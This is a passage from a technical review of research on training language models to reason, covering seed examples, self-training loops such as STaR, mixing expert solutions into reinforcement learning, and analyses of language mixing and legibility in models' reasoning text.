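- Version 3 added simple special cases near the start.
- Version 4 put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them, because people had tended to state a conclusion before the reasons for it.

For comparison, the team collected solutions to the same problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set and tested it on 256 recent competition problems:

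| Training examples | Average length in tokens | First-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 human solutions, version 1 | 2,679 | 5.5% |
| 50 human solutions, version 4 | 3,171 | 4.5% |
| Version 4, edited by a model | 2,591 | 7.8% |
| Version 4, edited by a model that saw sample reasoning | 1,367 | 10.0% |
| 4,953 solutions from a model without long reasoning | 1,214 | 11.5% |
| 50 QwQ solutions | 3,444 | 19.3% |
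| 50 QwQ solutions with wrong answers | 3,303 | 21.2% |

The human solutions were nearly as long as QwQ's, but the model trained on them did no better than the untrained base model with 20 examples in its prompt, which scored 5.4%. Short length therefore can't explain the poor result, and one edit that cut the human text by more than half doubled the score.

Extra length can also do harm. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a model to cut off correct solutions at the point where they had already supported their answers. Training on the shortened solutions gave better results.

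A lack of phrases of doubt, such as "but wait", didn't explain the human solutions' weaker results either. When Du and colleagues removed the ten most common of these phrases from QwQ's solutions, the trained model still scored 18.7%. Adding similar phrases to the human solutions hadn't helped. The researchers suspect the human set was hard to learn from because it mixed several authors' styles. If so, the problem lies with this collection, and a single careful author might avoid it.

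The small number of examples may have made inconsistency more harmful, because each model trained on its 50 examples about 50 times. QwQ's solutions also had advantages unrelated to being model-written. QwQ comes from the same developer as the model trained on its solutions, and the team could choose among 512 of its attempts at each problem. Even so, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 gained little from the same examples.

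### Why unlikely words do so much damage

In SFT, the push on a token's score depends on the gap between its target probability and its current one. Suppose the model gives the next token in a human solution a probability of 1%. If it spreads the other 99% evenly over 99 tokens, the downward push on each is only 0.01. If it instead gives 98% to a single alternative, the downward push on that token is 0.98. The network uses the same weights for many tasks, so overriding such a strong prediction can disturb unrelated abilities.

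A mathematical solution can trigger these corrections even if it contains no unfamiliar ideas. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the human author calls the roots of an equation a and b and refers to the relationship between roots and coefficients. Llama 3 uses r₁ and r₂ and cites "Vieta's formulas", the name for the same relationship. Training on the human text pushes the model towards different letters and phrases but teaches it no new mathematics.

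To test whether such tokens cause the harm, the researchers kept the human text but turned off training on every token with a perplexity above 2.5, which means a probability below 40%. This removed about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens from the training target, though the model still read them as context. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave these results after training on MATH, as percentages of its original scores:

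| Training text | Change on MATH | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | −17.8% | −14.1% |
| Human solutions, rephrased by the model | +4.8% | −1.1% |
| The model's own correct solutions | +9.6% | +0.3% |
| Human solutions, unlikely tokens masked | +6.4% | −0.3% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that authorship itself isn't the cause, since people wrote every token in it. Rephrasing was less reliable. When the much smaller Gemma 2 2B was trained on human solutions it had rephrased, its MATH score fell by 28.8%, more than after training on the originals. The researchers note that rephrasing can add invented content.

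Model-written text can do the same damage. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics solutions written by a much larger Qwen model, and the smaller model's average on three general tests fell from 81.1% to 76.5%. They traced the loss to tokens that the smaller model gave a low probability while giving a different token a high one. When they reduced the weight of tokens wherever the model strongly favored one prediction, the general average was 80.1%, and the mathematics score was almost the same as with ordinary training.

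However, masking every unlikely token could remove a seed example's new idea along with its unfamiliar phrasing. A seed is most valuable when it shows a reasoning step that the model would almost never produce, and the first tokens of such a step are unlikely by definition. The method of Diao and colleagues is more selective because it still trains fully on unlikely tokens where the model's predictions are uncertain, but it too would suppress a good idea that contradicts a confident prediction.

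### Turning expert solutions into reasoning a model can learn

Several 2026 methods are designed to keep the expert's idea but replace the wording. Mendes and colleagues show the model a problem with its expert solution and have it write out the full reasoning as if it were solving the problem alone. Reasoning models given this task tend to mention the solution and check their work less, so the researchers use two copies of the model for them. The copy without the solution proposes each token. The copy with the solution accepts that token if it assigns it a high enough probability, and otherwise supplies its own.

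The expanded text can still contain poor reasoning, because a model that has been shown a result may produce a weak justification for it. The researchers therefore add a third copy of the model that sees only a list of the solution's intermediate results, which encourages it to jump from one to the next. Training moves the learner towards the copy that sees the full solution and away from the copy that sees only the list.

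They tested this on 417 past AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all of 32 attempts. Training directly on the human solutions made the model worse, and so did STaR's hint method, in which the model explains the right answer in its own words. The researchers' own method improved results on harder benchmarks, especially when the model had many attempts. On these problems, the model needed both the expert's ideas and its own wording. The researchers didn't follow this training with reinforcement learning.

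Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, did. They showed Qwen3-4B-Instruct the first 80% of a human solution as a hint and asked it to solve the problem from the beginning. They trained it on the correct results for hard problems, together with correct solutions it had found without hints, and then ran reinforcement learning with DAPO:

| Seeds before reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
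|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 60.5% | 39.8% |
| The model's own correct solutions | 68.3% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| Own solutions plus hinted ones | 70.0% | 61.6% | 40.3% |

Another run used the human solutions unchanged. It did substantially worse than the run with hinted solutions, both before and after reinforcement learning. This is direct evidence that human wording can be a poor start for self-training even when the ideas are useful. The benefit of the hints was small, though, with a gain of 2.9 points on AIME 2024, or less than one problem out of 30.

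The hints led to some new solutions. In 64 attempts at each of 4,428 olympiad problems, the model solved about 259 problems only with hints and about 160 only without them. The model would probably also have solved some new problems in a second set of attempts without hints, so the net gain of about 99 is a better measure of what the hints added than the full 259.

An audit of a related method gives more reason for caution. In the method, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the model attempts a problem while a copy given the reference solution supplies target probabilities for each next token. The audit, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), confirmed that the solution helps the copy. On problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 12 times, the copy succeeded 64% of the time with the solution and 1% without it.

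Yet this advantage didn't reliably carry over to the learner. The largest improvements came when the copy used Qwen's extended thinking mode and the learner didn't, and they didn't depend on the copy seeing the solution. At 4 billion parameters, learners scored 15 points higher when the copy saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution. Even with the solution, the copy recognized at most about a quarter of faulty partial answers. An improvement after training with expert solutions therefore can't be attributed to the expertise without a matching run that leaves the solutions out.

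### Reasoning text from a different problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, questioned whether reasoning text needs to make sense at all. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps that a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the resulting path. For a second set, the researchers shuffled these records so that each maze came with the search for an unrelated one. They then applied GRPO to both models, testing them here on the kind of maze they had trained on:

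| Search records | Corridor mazes, before and after GRPO | Cave-like mazes, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9%, 89.6% | 56.2%, 89.1% |
| From other mazes | 83.3%, 99.5% | 89.1%, 98.5% |

A model trained on corridor mazes without search records reached 10.0%, so the records helped even when they described the wrong maze. Reinforcement learning didn't make the reasoning follow the algorithm more closely. For the model trained on correct records of cave-like mazes, the share of right answers that came with a fully valid search fell from 81% to 43% as accuracy rose.

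The consistency of the records seems to have mattered more than their meaning. As the researchers shuffled a larger share of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered. This may be because a model whose records are never relevant learns to work out the path from the maze itself and uses the record only as extra room for computation.

That is less plausible for a long calculation in which each line uses the result of the last. The deliberately absurd solutions in *Shape of Thought* did lasting harm, and meaningless filler barely improved Llama's performance at Countdown in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Mazes also have a fixed vocabulary and format, unlike ordinary mathematical writing. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, but on the same kind of task. Their result undermines the assumption that careful human reasoning must be the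 best training text because every step is right, but it doesn't show that a model can learn mathematics from steps that are all wrong.

### What human experts can still supply

A model can benefit from human knowledge even when people don't write the reasoning it trains on. All the mathematics experiments above rely on problems that people wrote, and on answers that let a program check the results. Expert solutions can also help where there is no simple answer to check. Mendes and colleagues used 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions by a coach of the American team. Training on expanded versions of these solutions improved Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on several mathematics benchmarks.

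An expert may supply decisions without explaining them. *LeAct* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes reasoning that might have led to an expert's action, then filters it against what the expert did. Its experts were other AI systems, including a poker program, but human professionals also make many decisions they can't fully explain.

Training a model to imitate answers without reasoning is a riskier way to use such material. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on such answers cut a reasoning model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter. The model avoided this loss when it learned from a copy of itself that was given the answers.

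Knowledge that a model lacks is harder to pass on than a hint or a decision. Even when shown most of a human solution, Qwen3-4B solved only 71% of the olympiad problems that Wu, Li and colleagues gave it. They attribute this partly to an unreliable checker and partly to solutions that used advanced mathematics the model hadn't learned. Stronger models have fewer such gaps. Qiu and Agarwal tested Qwen3 models on 2,242 of the hardest MATH problems. The smallest model failed all 12 attempts on 111 problems, while one about five times its size did so on only 35. As the easy gaps close, filling the remaining ones requires more specialized experts. Mendes and colleagues cite an estimate that these experts' solutions may cost over $1,000 each.

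## Experiments on whether later training corrects the start

A poor start matters less if later training corrects it. Most experiments with seed examples stop too early to show whether it does, but work on self-training loops shows how a model can lose its early habits or get stuck in them.

### STaR and its ten worked examples

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built one of the first self-training loops for language models that reason in words. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and questions that had answers but no worked solutions. Each round had four steps:

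1. The model answers every question after reading a prompt with a few worked examples. For questions about everyday knowledge, these were ten examples written by people.
2. A program keeps the solutions that reach the right answer.
3. The model retries each question it got wrong, this time with the right answer as a hint. Solutions that now reach the answer join the collection, with the hint removed.
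4. SFT trains the original GPT-J on the collection, and the resulting model writes the next round's solutions.

This falls between a cold start and a warm one, because the model reads the human examples before it learns from its own attempts. The loop clearly beat both prompting alone and training on bare answers:

| How GPT-J learned | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
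|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| SFT on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger than GPT-J scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after training on answers alone. On adding numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J went from almost no correct answers to 89.5% in 16 rounds of training. But progress stalled on GSM8K. After 36 rounds without hints, the model had produced correct solutions to only a quarter of the training questions, and hints led to solutions for only 0.5% of the questions.

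Keeping the human examples in the text during fine-tuning raised the CommonsenseQA score from 60.9% to 68.8% without hints, and from 69.9% to 72.5% with them. When Zelikman and colleagues left the examples out of the prompt in later rounds, the model's solutions drifted further and further from the originals. In this loop, at least, the human style seems to have lasted only while the examples stayed in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues saw the drift as a possible benefit, since the model might be less limited by the quality of its first examples.

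STaR failed with the older and weaker GPT-2, even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that a model must do better than chance in the first round. The threshold can be low, since GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums.

Later methods make more use of failed attempts. V-STaR trains a second model on right and wrong solutions so that it can judge new ones, and GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers directly. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning as the standard approach today. STaR does little for some newer models. When Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) reran it on MATH problems in *EPICAR*, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 49.5% for Qwen-3-8B, hardly moved for Llama-3-8B, and fell from 41.4% to 38.2% for Qwen-3-1.7B.

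### How further training could correct a start

Seed examples are fixed, but each round of self-training draws new attempts, and better strategies pass the filter more often. In the earlier example, filtering by answer keeps 50% of the attempts that use strategy A and 90% of those that use B. If fine-tuning reproduces the mixture of kept solutions exactly, the odds of B against A grow by a factor of 1.8 per round. B overtakes A after eight rounds if training starts from the untouched base model, and after 16 if it starts from the model seeded on A.

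Restarting from the original model, as STaR does every round and Ring-Zero did once, may help too, because it discards any accidental damage that earlier training did to the network. But the restarted model still picks up the previous model's habits of reasoning, since it imitates solutions that the previous model wrote.

In reinforcement learning, much depends on the reference model. If developers take the reference after seeding, the penalty for drifting from it protects whatever the seeds taught. The formula for the penalized optimum shows how strong this protection can be. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55. Replacing the reference with the trained model allows another period of training to multiply the odds again. The table shows how often the model would then choose B over A:

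| Reference model | Training from the base model | Training from the model seeded on A |
|---|---|---|
| Never replaced | 44% | 0.6% |
| Replaced once | 98% | 23% |
| Replaced twice | Over 99.9% | 94% |

With a fixed reference model, the seeded model would almost never use the better strategy, B, however long it trained. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps, and many researchers now drop the penalty for moving away from the reference. Without the penalty, the model is freer to change, but it still has to sample B before it can learn that B works.

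### How it could entrench one

Filtering by answer also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. Suppose half of a model's attempts are guesses, and the other half use sound reasoning that succeeds 60% of the time. Guesses then make up 45% of the solutions that pass the filter on yes-or-no questions, 25% on questions with five choices, and almost none on questions with open-ended numerical answers.

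Zelikman and colleagues found that some correct solutions on CommonsenseQA, which has five choices per question, contained empty reasoning. Sometimes the model writes that the answer must have a certain property and that its chosen answer has it, without explaining why. They also sampled more randomly, which should bring up rarer strategies, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. On arithmetic, random sampling also made the model's working meaningless, and the model stopped improving.

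The main STaR runs mostly took the model's most likely solution to each question, so a strategy that the model would use 1% of the time might never appear. Reinforcement learning samples solutions at random, but with plain gradient training the model still learns common strategies faster than rare ones.

A model could keep the style of its seed examples longer than it keeps a strategy learned from them, because a reward for correct answers doesn't favour one style over another. That would fit DeepSeek-R1's sample solution, which still used "I" after reinforcement learning.

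Yeom and colleagues argue that loops like STaR also entrench overconfidence, because a model that trains only on its successes never learns what its failures look like. They asked models whether their own answers were correct and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. STaR widened the gap for Qwen-3-4B from 0.09 to 0.27, but slightly narrowed it for Qwen-3-8B and hardly changed it for the Llama models. Their own method, which also trains the model to label its attempts as right or wrong, cut the gap for Llama-3-3B from 0.38 to 0.11 but made the smallest Qwen model worse.

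### A model that stopped reasoning in code

The most concrete example of a model losing a useful strategy comes from training without seed examples. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to several models, including two Qwen2.5-Math base models, which reason about mathematics in both prose and code. At the start, prose was more accurate on the practice problems, but code was more accurate on the Minerva benchmark. As training went on, the models used code less and less on Minerva, until they mostly used prose.

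The table shows the effect on Minerva, along with a remedy called SELF that Nguyen and colleagues developed:

| Model and measure | Base model | After GRPO | After SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, pass@1 | 16.8% | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, pass@256 | 70.7% | 65.1% | 68.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, pass@1 | 11.6% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, pass@256 | 66.9% | 60.7% | 71.7% |

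GRPO made the models much better on a first attempt and didn't lower their average accuracy, but it reduced their coverage. Nguyen and colleagues report that performance dropped on the problems where the models had used code.

They trace the loss to interference between problems. When training changes the probability of one solution, the log-probability of another changes by roughly

learning rate × advantage × overlap

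where the overlap is the dot product of the two solutions' gradients. It measures how far an update that favours the first solution also favours the second. Rewarding prose on one problem can thus make prose more likely on a problem where code would have worked better. Nguyen and colleagues tracked correct solutions that the base model had written and found that updates increasingly lowered their probability. Where this interference was stronger, pass@128 fell further.

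The reward did favor the better strategy for the practice problems. The harm came when the model used that strategy on problems of another kind, so more varied practice problems might have kept the model using code. The change of strategy also can't explain every loss of coverage in the study. On the 2025 AIME, GRPO cut a Llama model's coverage from 48.2% to 25.3%.

SELF trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, so easy problems can't dominate the training. It also reverses the usual KL penalty, which averages over the trained model's own answers and so barely penalizes the model for dropping a solution. SELF averages over the base model's answers instead, which penalizes the model for abandoning them. This keeps the model closer to its start, which helps if the start contains many useful strategies. After narrow seeding, the same penalty could preserve the damage,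 unless developers computed it from the model as it was before seeding.

### Early experience and the value of resets

Deep reinforcement learning has a related problem called the *primacy bias*. A network that trains heavily on its earliest experience can fit it so closely that it learns less from better experience later. Networks also gradually lose their ability to adapt, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Nguyen and colleagues recount that this loss is especially pronounced in reinforcement learning, where the data keep changing as the model does. Proposed remedies include self-distillation and resetting some of the network's parameters.

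STaR's restarts and Ring-Zero's self-distillation stage resemble these remedies, although their developers used them for other reasons. Primacy bias is only loosely comparable to the effect of seed examples. It is best known from agents that start with random weights and reuse their early experience many times, whereas a language model starts with extensive pretraining and usually practises on fresh attempts. Training repeatedly on a few dozen worked solutions is closer to the conditions that cause primacy bias. If the bias does affect models trained on seed examples, a lasting deficit like the one in *SimpleRL-Zoo* could come from a network that has become less able to learn, as well as from missing strategies, and more samples alone might not fix it.

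### Mixing expert solutions into reinforcement learning

Developers can bring in expert solutions during reinforcement learning instead of correcting a seeded start. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, the best-known method for doing this. The expert solutions all came from DeepSeek-R1 rather than from people.

For each problem, LUFFY puts one of these solutions in a group with seven of the model's own attempts. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all seven attempts fail, the expert solution gets an advantage of +0.875. If six succeed, it gets +0.125, and if all seven succeed, it gets 0. The model therefore imitates the expert solutions most on problems it fails and gradually stops as it improves.

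At first, this mixture made the model's outputs less varied. The model mainly reinforced expert tokens that it already found likely, and neglected the unfamiliar ones. LUFFY corrects for this by replacing each expert token's probability p in the training objective with p/(p + 0.1). *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which used LUFFY as a comparison, also settled on 0.1 after trying a smaller and a larger value. The table shows how hard each method pushes up the score of an expert token, before multiplying by the advantage:

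| Token's current probability | SFT | Simple mixture | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

LUFFY pushes rare tokens harder than common ones, as SFT does, but far more gently.

Yan and colleagues reported that LUFFY beat both reinforcement learning alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In 2026, Limozin and colleagues found that two software faults had weakened the SFT in that comparison. One, in a widely used library called DeepSpeed, discarded most of each batch's training signal when developers used a memory-saving option. The other gave the wrong weight to examples of different lengths. The DeepSpeed fault did most of the damage, and it didn't affect LUFFY itself. With both faults corrected, the order reversed:

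| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reported by | Six mathematics tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | Yan and colleagues | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Yan and colleagues | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | Yan and colleagues | 50.1% | 57.8% |
| LUFFY, repeated | Limozin and colleagues | 46.3% | 58.0% |
| Corrected SFT only | Limozin and colleagues | 52.2% | 52.4% |
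| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | Limozin and colleagues | 57.0% | 59.9% |

In mathematics, SFT followed by only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, instead of 500, still beat all the mixed methods. The difference was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 43.7% with SFT and reinforcement learning and 21.5% with the best mixed method. After SFT, Llama began reinforcement learning with a reward of about 60% on its practice problems, while the mixed methods began near zero and improved slowly.

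In one of these runs, later training corrected a weakness in the start. After SFT alone, the corrected Qwen model scored 24.6% on GPQA, about what guessing would give on its four-choice science questions. Reinforcement learning raised this to 40.6%, even though the model practised only mathematics. Yan and colleagues had got 40.4% with reinforcement learning alone, but their seeded model stayed at 24.2% after reinforcement learning. A software fault may partly explain the apparent lasting harm from seeding, though the two teams' runs also differed in other ways.

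The DeepSpeed fault had existed since September 2024, and several popular training programs use that library, so some older experiments may have underestimated what seeding can do. The corrected result used about 46,000 long solutions by a strong reasoning model, so it doesn't show that a small set of human solutions would work as well.

### Giving only the opening steps

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used reference solutions, including human-written ones, without training the model to imitate them. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they showed the model longer and longer openings of the reference solution and chose the shortest that led to at least one success. If none did, they used a random opening covering less than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on an equal mix of problems with and without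 these hints. The model learned only from what it wrote after the hint.

The table compares this with other ways of training on the same hard problems. The first two columns of scores are for those training problems, without hints:

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Seeds: full reference solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
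| Seeds: openings, with the model's own successful continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |

The hints were especially useful when the model also practised on 1,000 easier problems. Without hints, the easier problems dominated training, and the model's first-attempt accuracy on the hard ones was only 2.2%, compared with 14.0% with hints. On HMMT 2025 the hints raised accuracy from 37.0% to 40.5%, but on AIME 2025 they made almost no difference (61.9% to 62.0%).

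A model that learns to finish a solution doesn't automatically learn to begin one. Qu and colleagues think training with hints helps models solve problems without them because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, and so practise some of the steps the hint gave them. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them.

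It's unclear from the paper whether the two seeded models were scored before or after reinforcement learning. In a separate test, the model seeded on openings and continuations did go through reinforcement learning. Its outputs remained much less varied throughout, and it solved virtually no more hard problems than a model that had started without seeds. This is some of the most direct evidence that later training can fail to undo a narrow start.

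People may have written only the openings of those seeds, so the result doesn't show that human reasoning was the cause. Training for three passes over solutions to a small set of problems could narrow a model's outputs no matter who wrote the solutions. Qu and colleagues also did their SFT with TRL, which can inherit the DeepSpeed fault, and their published settings don't show whether they used the affected option.

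Guidance can also be a critique of the model's own attempt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, found that Qwen2.5-7B stopped improving after about 120 steps of reinforcement learning, when it still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. When told only that its solution was wrong, the model solved 7% of these questions, and adding the correct answer did no better. With a step-by-step critique from another model, it solved 55%. Four attempts are too few to prove that the model can't solve a question, since a model with a 30% chance of success would fail all four 24% of the time. Still, the comparison suggests that STaR's hints added so little on GSM8K because a model may need to know where its reasoning went wrong, which it can't learn from the correct answer alone.

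When all of a model's attempts at a question fail, one training method adds some of the model's revised solutions to the group of attempts. On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy across eight tests was about 4.5 points higher with this method than with GRPO. The method also worked with critiques the model wrote itself, so it doesn't necessarily need an outside expert.

### Rewarding varied sets of answers

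Poly-EPO uses no expert solutions and instead changes what the reward favours. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score answers in sets. A language model first sorts the answers by reasoning strategy, with instructions to ignore differences in wording and tone. A set's score is

share of correct answers × (number of different strategies / number of answers)

Suppose three answers in a set of four are correct and use the same strategy. If the fourth is also correct and uses that strategy, the set scores 1 × 1/4, or 0.25. If the fourth is wrong but uses a new strategy, the set scores 0.75 × 2/4, or 0.375. The set therefore scores higher with a failed attempt at a new strategy than with another correct answer that repeats the usual one. A set with no correct answers scores 0, however varied they are. Each answer's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus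 the average score of all the sets.

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems and compared Poly-EPO with GRPO. They also tested a version of GRPO that adds a bonus to each answer's reward for unusual strategies. On the test sets, the base model overtook both versions of GRPO with as few as 32 attempts. Poly-EPO kept improving with more attempts, and its pass@k was up to 20% higher.

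The number of different strategies among correct answers began to fall after about 200 steps of GRPO. With the bonus it stayed level, and with Poly-EPO it rose steadily. This measure is biased towards Poly-EPO, because the model that counted the strategies had also supplied the reward for them. The pass@k results don't have this problem, since they depend only on whether answers are correct.

These runs began without seed examples, so they show that a suitable reward can prevent narrowing but not that it can reverse it. Poly-EPO could make a rare strategy common faster than GRPO does, but only once the model has tried that strategy.

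### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies only the seeds and tracks their influence over a long training run. Such an experiment would start with three versions of one base model, one given no seeds, one given human-written seeds, and one given the same solutions reworded by a model. All three would then train on the same problems, with the same rewards and length limits. The researchers would repeat each run several times and measure style, the share of solutions using each strategy, and pass@k at regular intervals.

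The length of the runs matters because some habits appear late. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found its deficits within about 100 rounds, Limozin and colleagues trained for 500 steps, and POPE's settings specify 1,000. In R1-Zero's longer run, the word "wait" became common only after step 8,000. A seeded model that still trails after 1,000 steps may never catch up, or it may need several thousand more. DeepSeek's later stages can't settle this, because each brought new data or rewards as well as more training.

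## Analyses of reasoning text: language, readability and human error patterns

Two models can get the same score on a mathematics test even if one switches languages halfway through its reasoning, or its answer is already determined before it writes anything. Researchers therefore study the reasoning text itself. They label its steps, rate its readability, cut it short to see whether the answer changes, and give models tests that psychologists designed for people.

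### The mix of steps in a solution

In the 1980s, Alan Schoenfeld recorded students and mathematicians talking through problems, and divided their work into stages such as planning, exploring and checking. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, applied a version with eight stages to solutions by 15 models. People labelled 7,067 sentences by hand. GPT-5 agreed with 86% of their labels, slightly more than the other models the team tried, so it labelled the full set of about 411,000 sentences. The table shows how much of their text some of the models gave to four of the stages:

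| Model | Analysing | Carrying out a method | Exploring | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, without reasoning training | 23% | 46% | 1% | 3% |
| QwQ-32B | 25% | 36% | 14% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 36% | 9% | 10% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 25% | 36% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 27% | 34% | 13% | 11% |

The distilled models, one of which has only 1.5 billion parameters, divide their text much as R1 does, so imitation can pass on the overall pattern of a teacher's reasoning even to a far smaller model. The percentages don't show whether the checking catches any mistakes, however. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, has a similar profile, so how a model came to reason this way can't be inferred from the profile alone. The categories also come from studies of people, so sorting any text into them makes it look somewhat human.

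What a model does after exploring seems to matter for accuracy. In correct solutions, models more often went back to analyse the problem or review their progress, while in wrong ones they tended to carry on with the method or stop early.

### Switching between English and Chinese

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced language mixing through the stages of training. They gave models the MATH-500 problems in Chinese and in English, and counted the answers that switched between the two languages, ignoring formulas. These are the results for the Chinese questions:

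| Model | Latest kind of training | Answers that mix languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instructions and human preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | The same, in a later release | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instructions and human preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from a cold start | 10.9% |
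| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning from a warm start | 27.1% |

None of these models mixed languages more than 0.6% of the time on English questions. Training on tidy examples and human ratings seems to suppress mixing, and rewarding only the answer seems to bring it back.

By this count, R1 mixed languages more often than R1-Zero, the opposite of what DeepSeek reported. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that this may be because they always took a model's most likely next token instead of sampling. The result also depends on the measure, since only 0.38% of R1's text was in the other language, compared with 0.82% of R1-Zero's. R1 switched more often, but for much shorter stretches. DeepSeek's language reward counted words, so it penalized a long passage in the wrong language far more than a borrowed term.

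Some language switches have an obvious use. The English word "undefined" is one token for QwQ, while either Chinese equivalent is two tokens and more ambiguous. In other cases, the model switched languages completely when it got stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem. In a smaller model's training run, mixed-language answers received higher rewards than single-language answers to the same questions, so GRPO made mixing more common.

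To test whether mixing languages helps, the researchers blocked every English word while QwQ-32B-Preview answered the Chinese questions. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. It had apparently learned to switch to English in general, even on problems where its Chinese reasoning was stronger. When a small classifier predicted which switches would help and steered the model accordingly, accuracy rose by 2.92 points.

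The loss of 5.6 points probably overstates how much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in one language. Blocking English also removed technical terms and stock phrases, such as "Final Answer", that the model usually wrote in English. A model trained to reason in one language throughout might not have this problem. DeepSeek's language reward, for example, reduced its small model's accuracy only slightly.

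In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied more than 80,000 pieces of reasoning in a wider range of languages. Correct answers were more common when the reasoning was mostly in English, when switches preserved the meaning, and when the languages were more evenly mixed. Wrong answers were more common when models switched often, but the switching may not have caused the errors, because models may switch more on hard problems, as QwQ did. Lin and Jurgens also found that a small, carefully chosen set of examples can change how a model switches, so developers could use seed examples to teach useful mixing as well as to remove mixing.

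### Reasoning that people can't follow

Some reasoning is hard to read in any language. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, compared 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were much easier to read. The problem affected R1 as well as R1-Zero, so R1's readable seed examples evidently hadn't prevented it.

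A later test cast doubt on how common the problem is. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports running the same code on R1 through a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original test, 29.4% of answers scored above 7, but in the new one none scored above 5. Both companies appear to have run the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the gap. A reader of the post reported similar trouble reproducing the original result. Some of the nonsense may therefore come from the way a company runs the model, and the 29.4% is a poor estimate of what R1's training produced.

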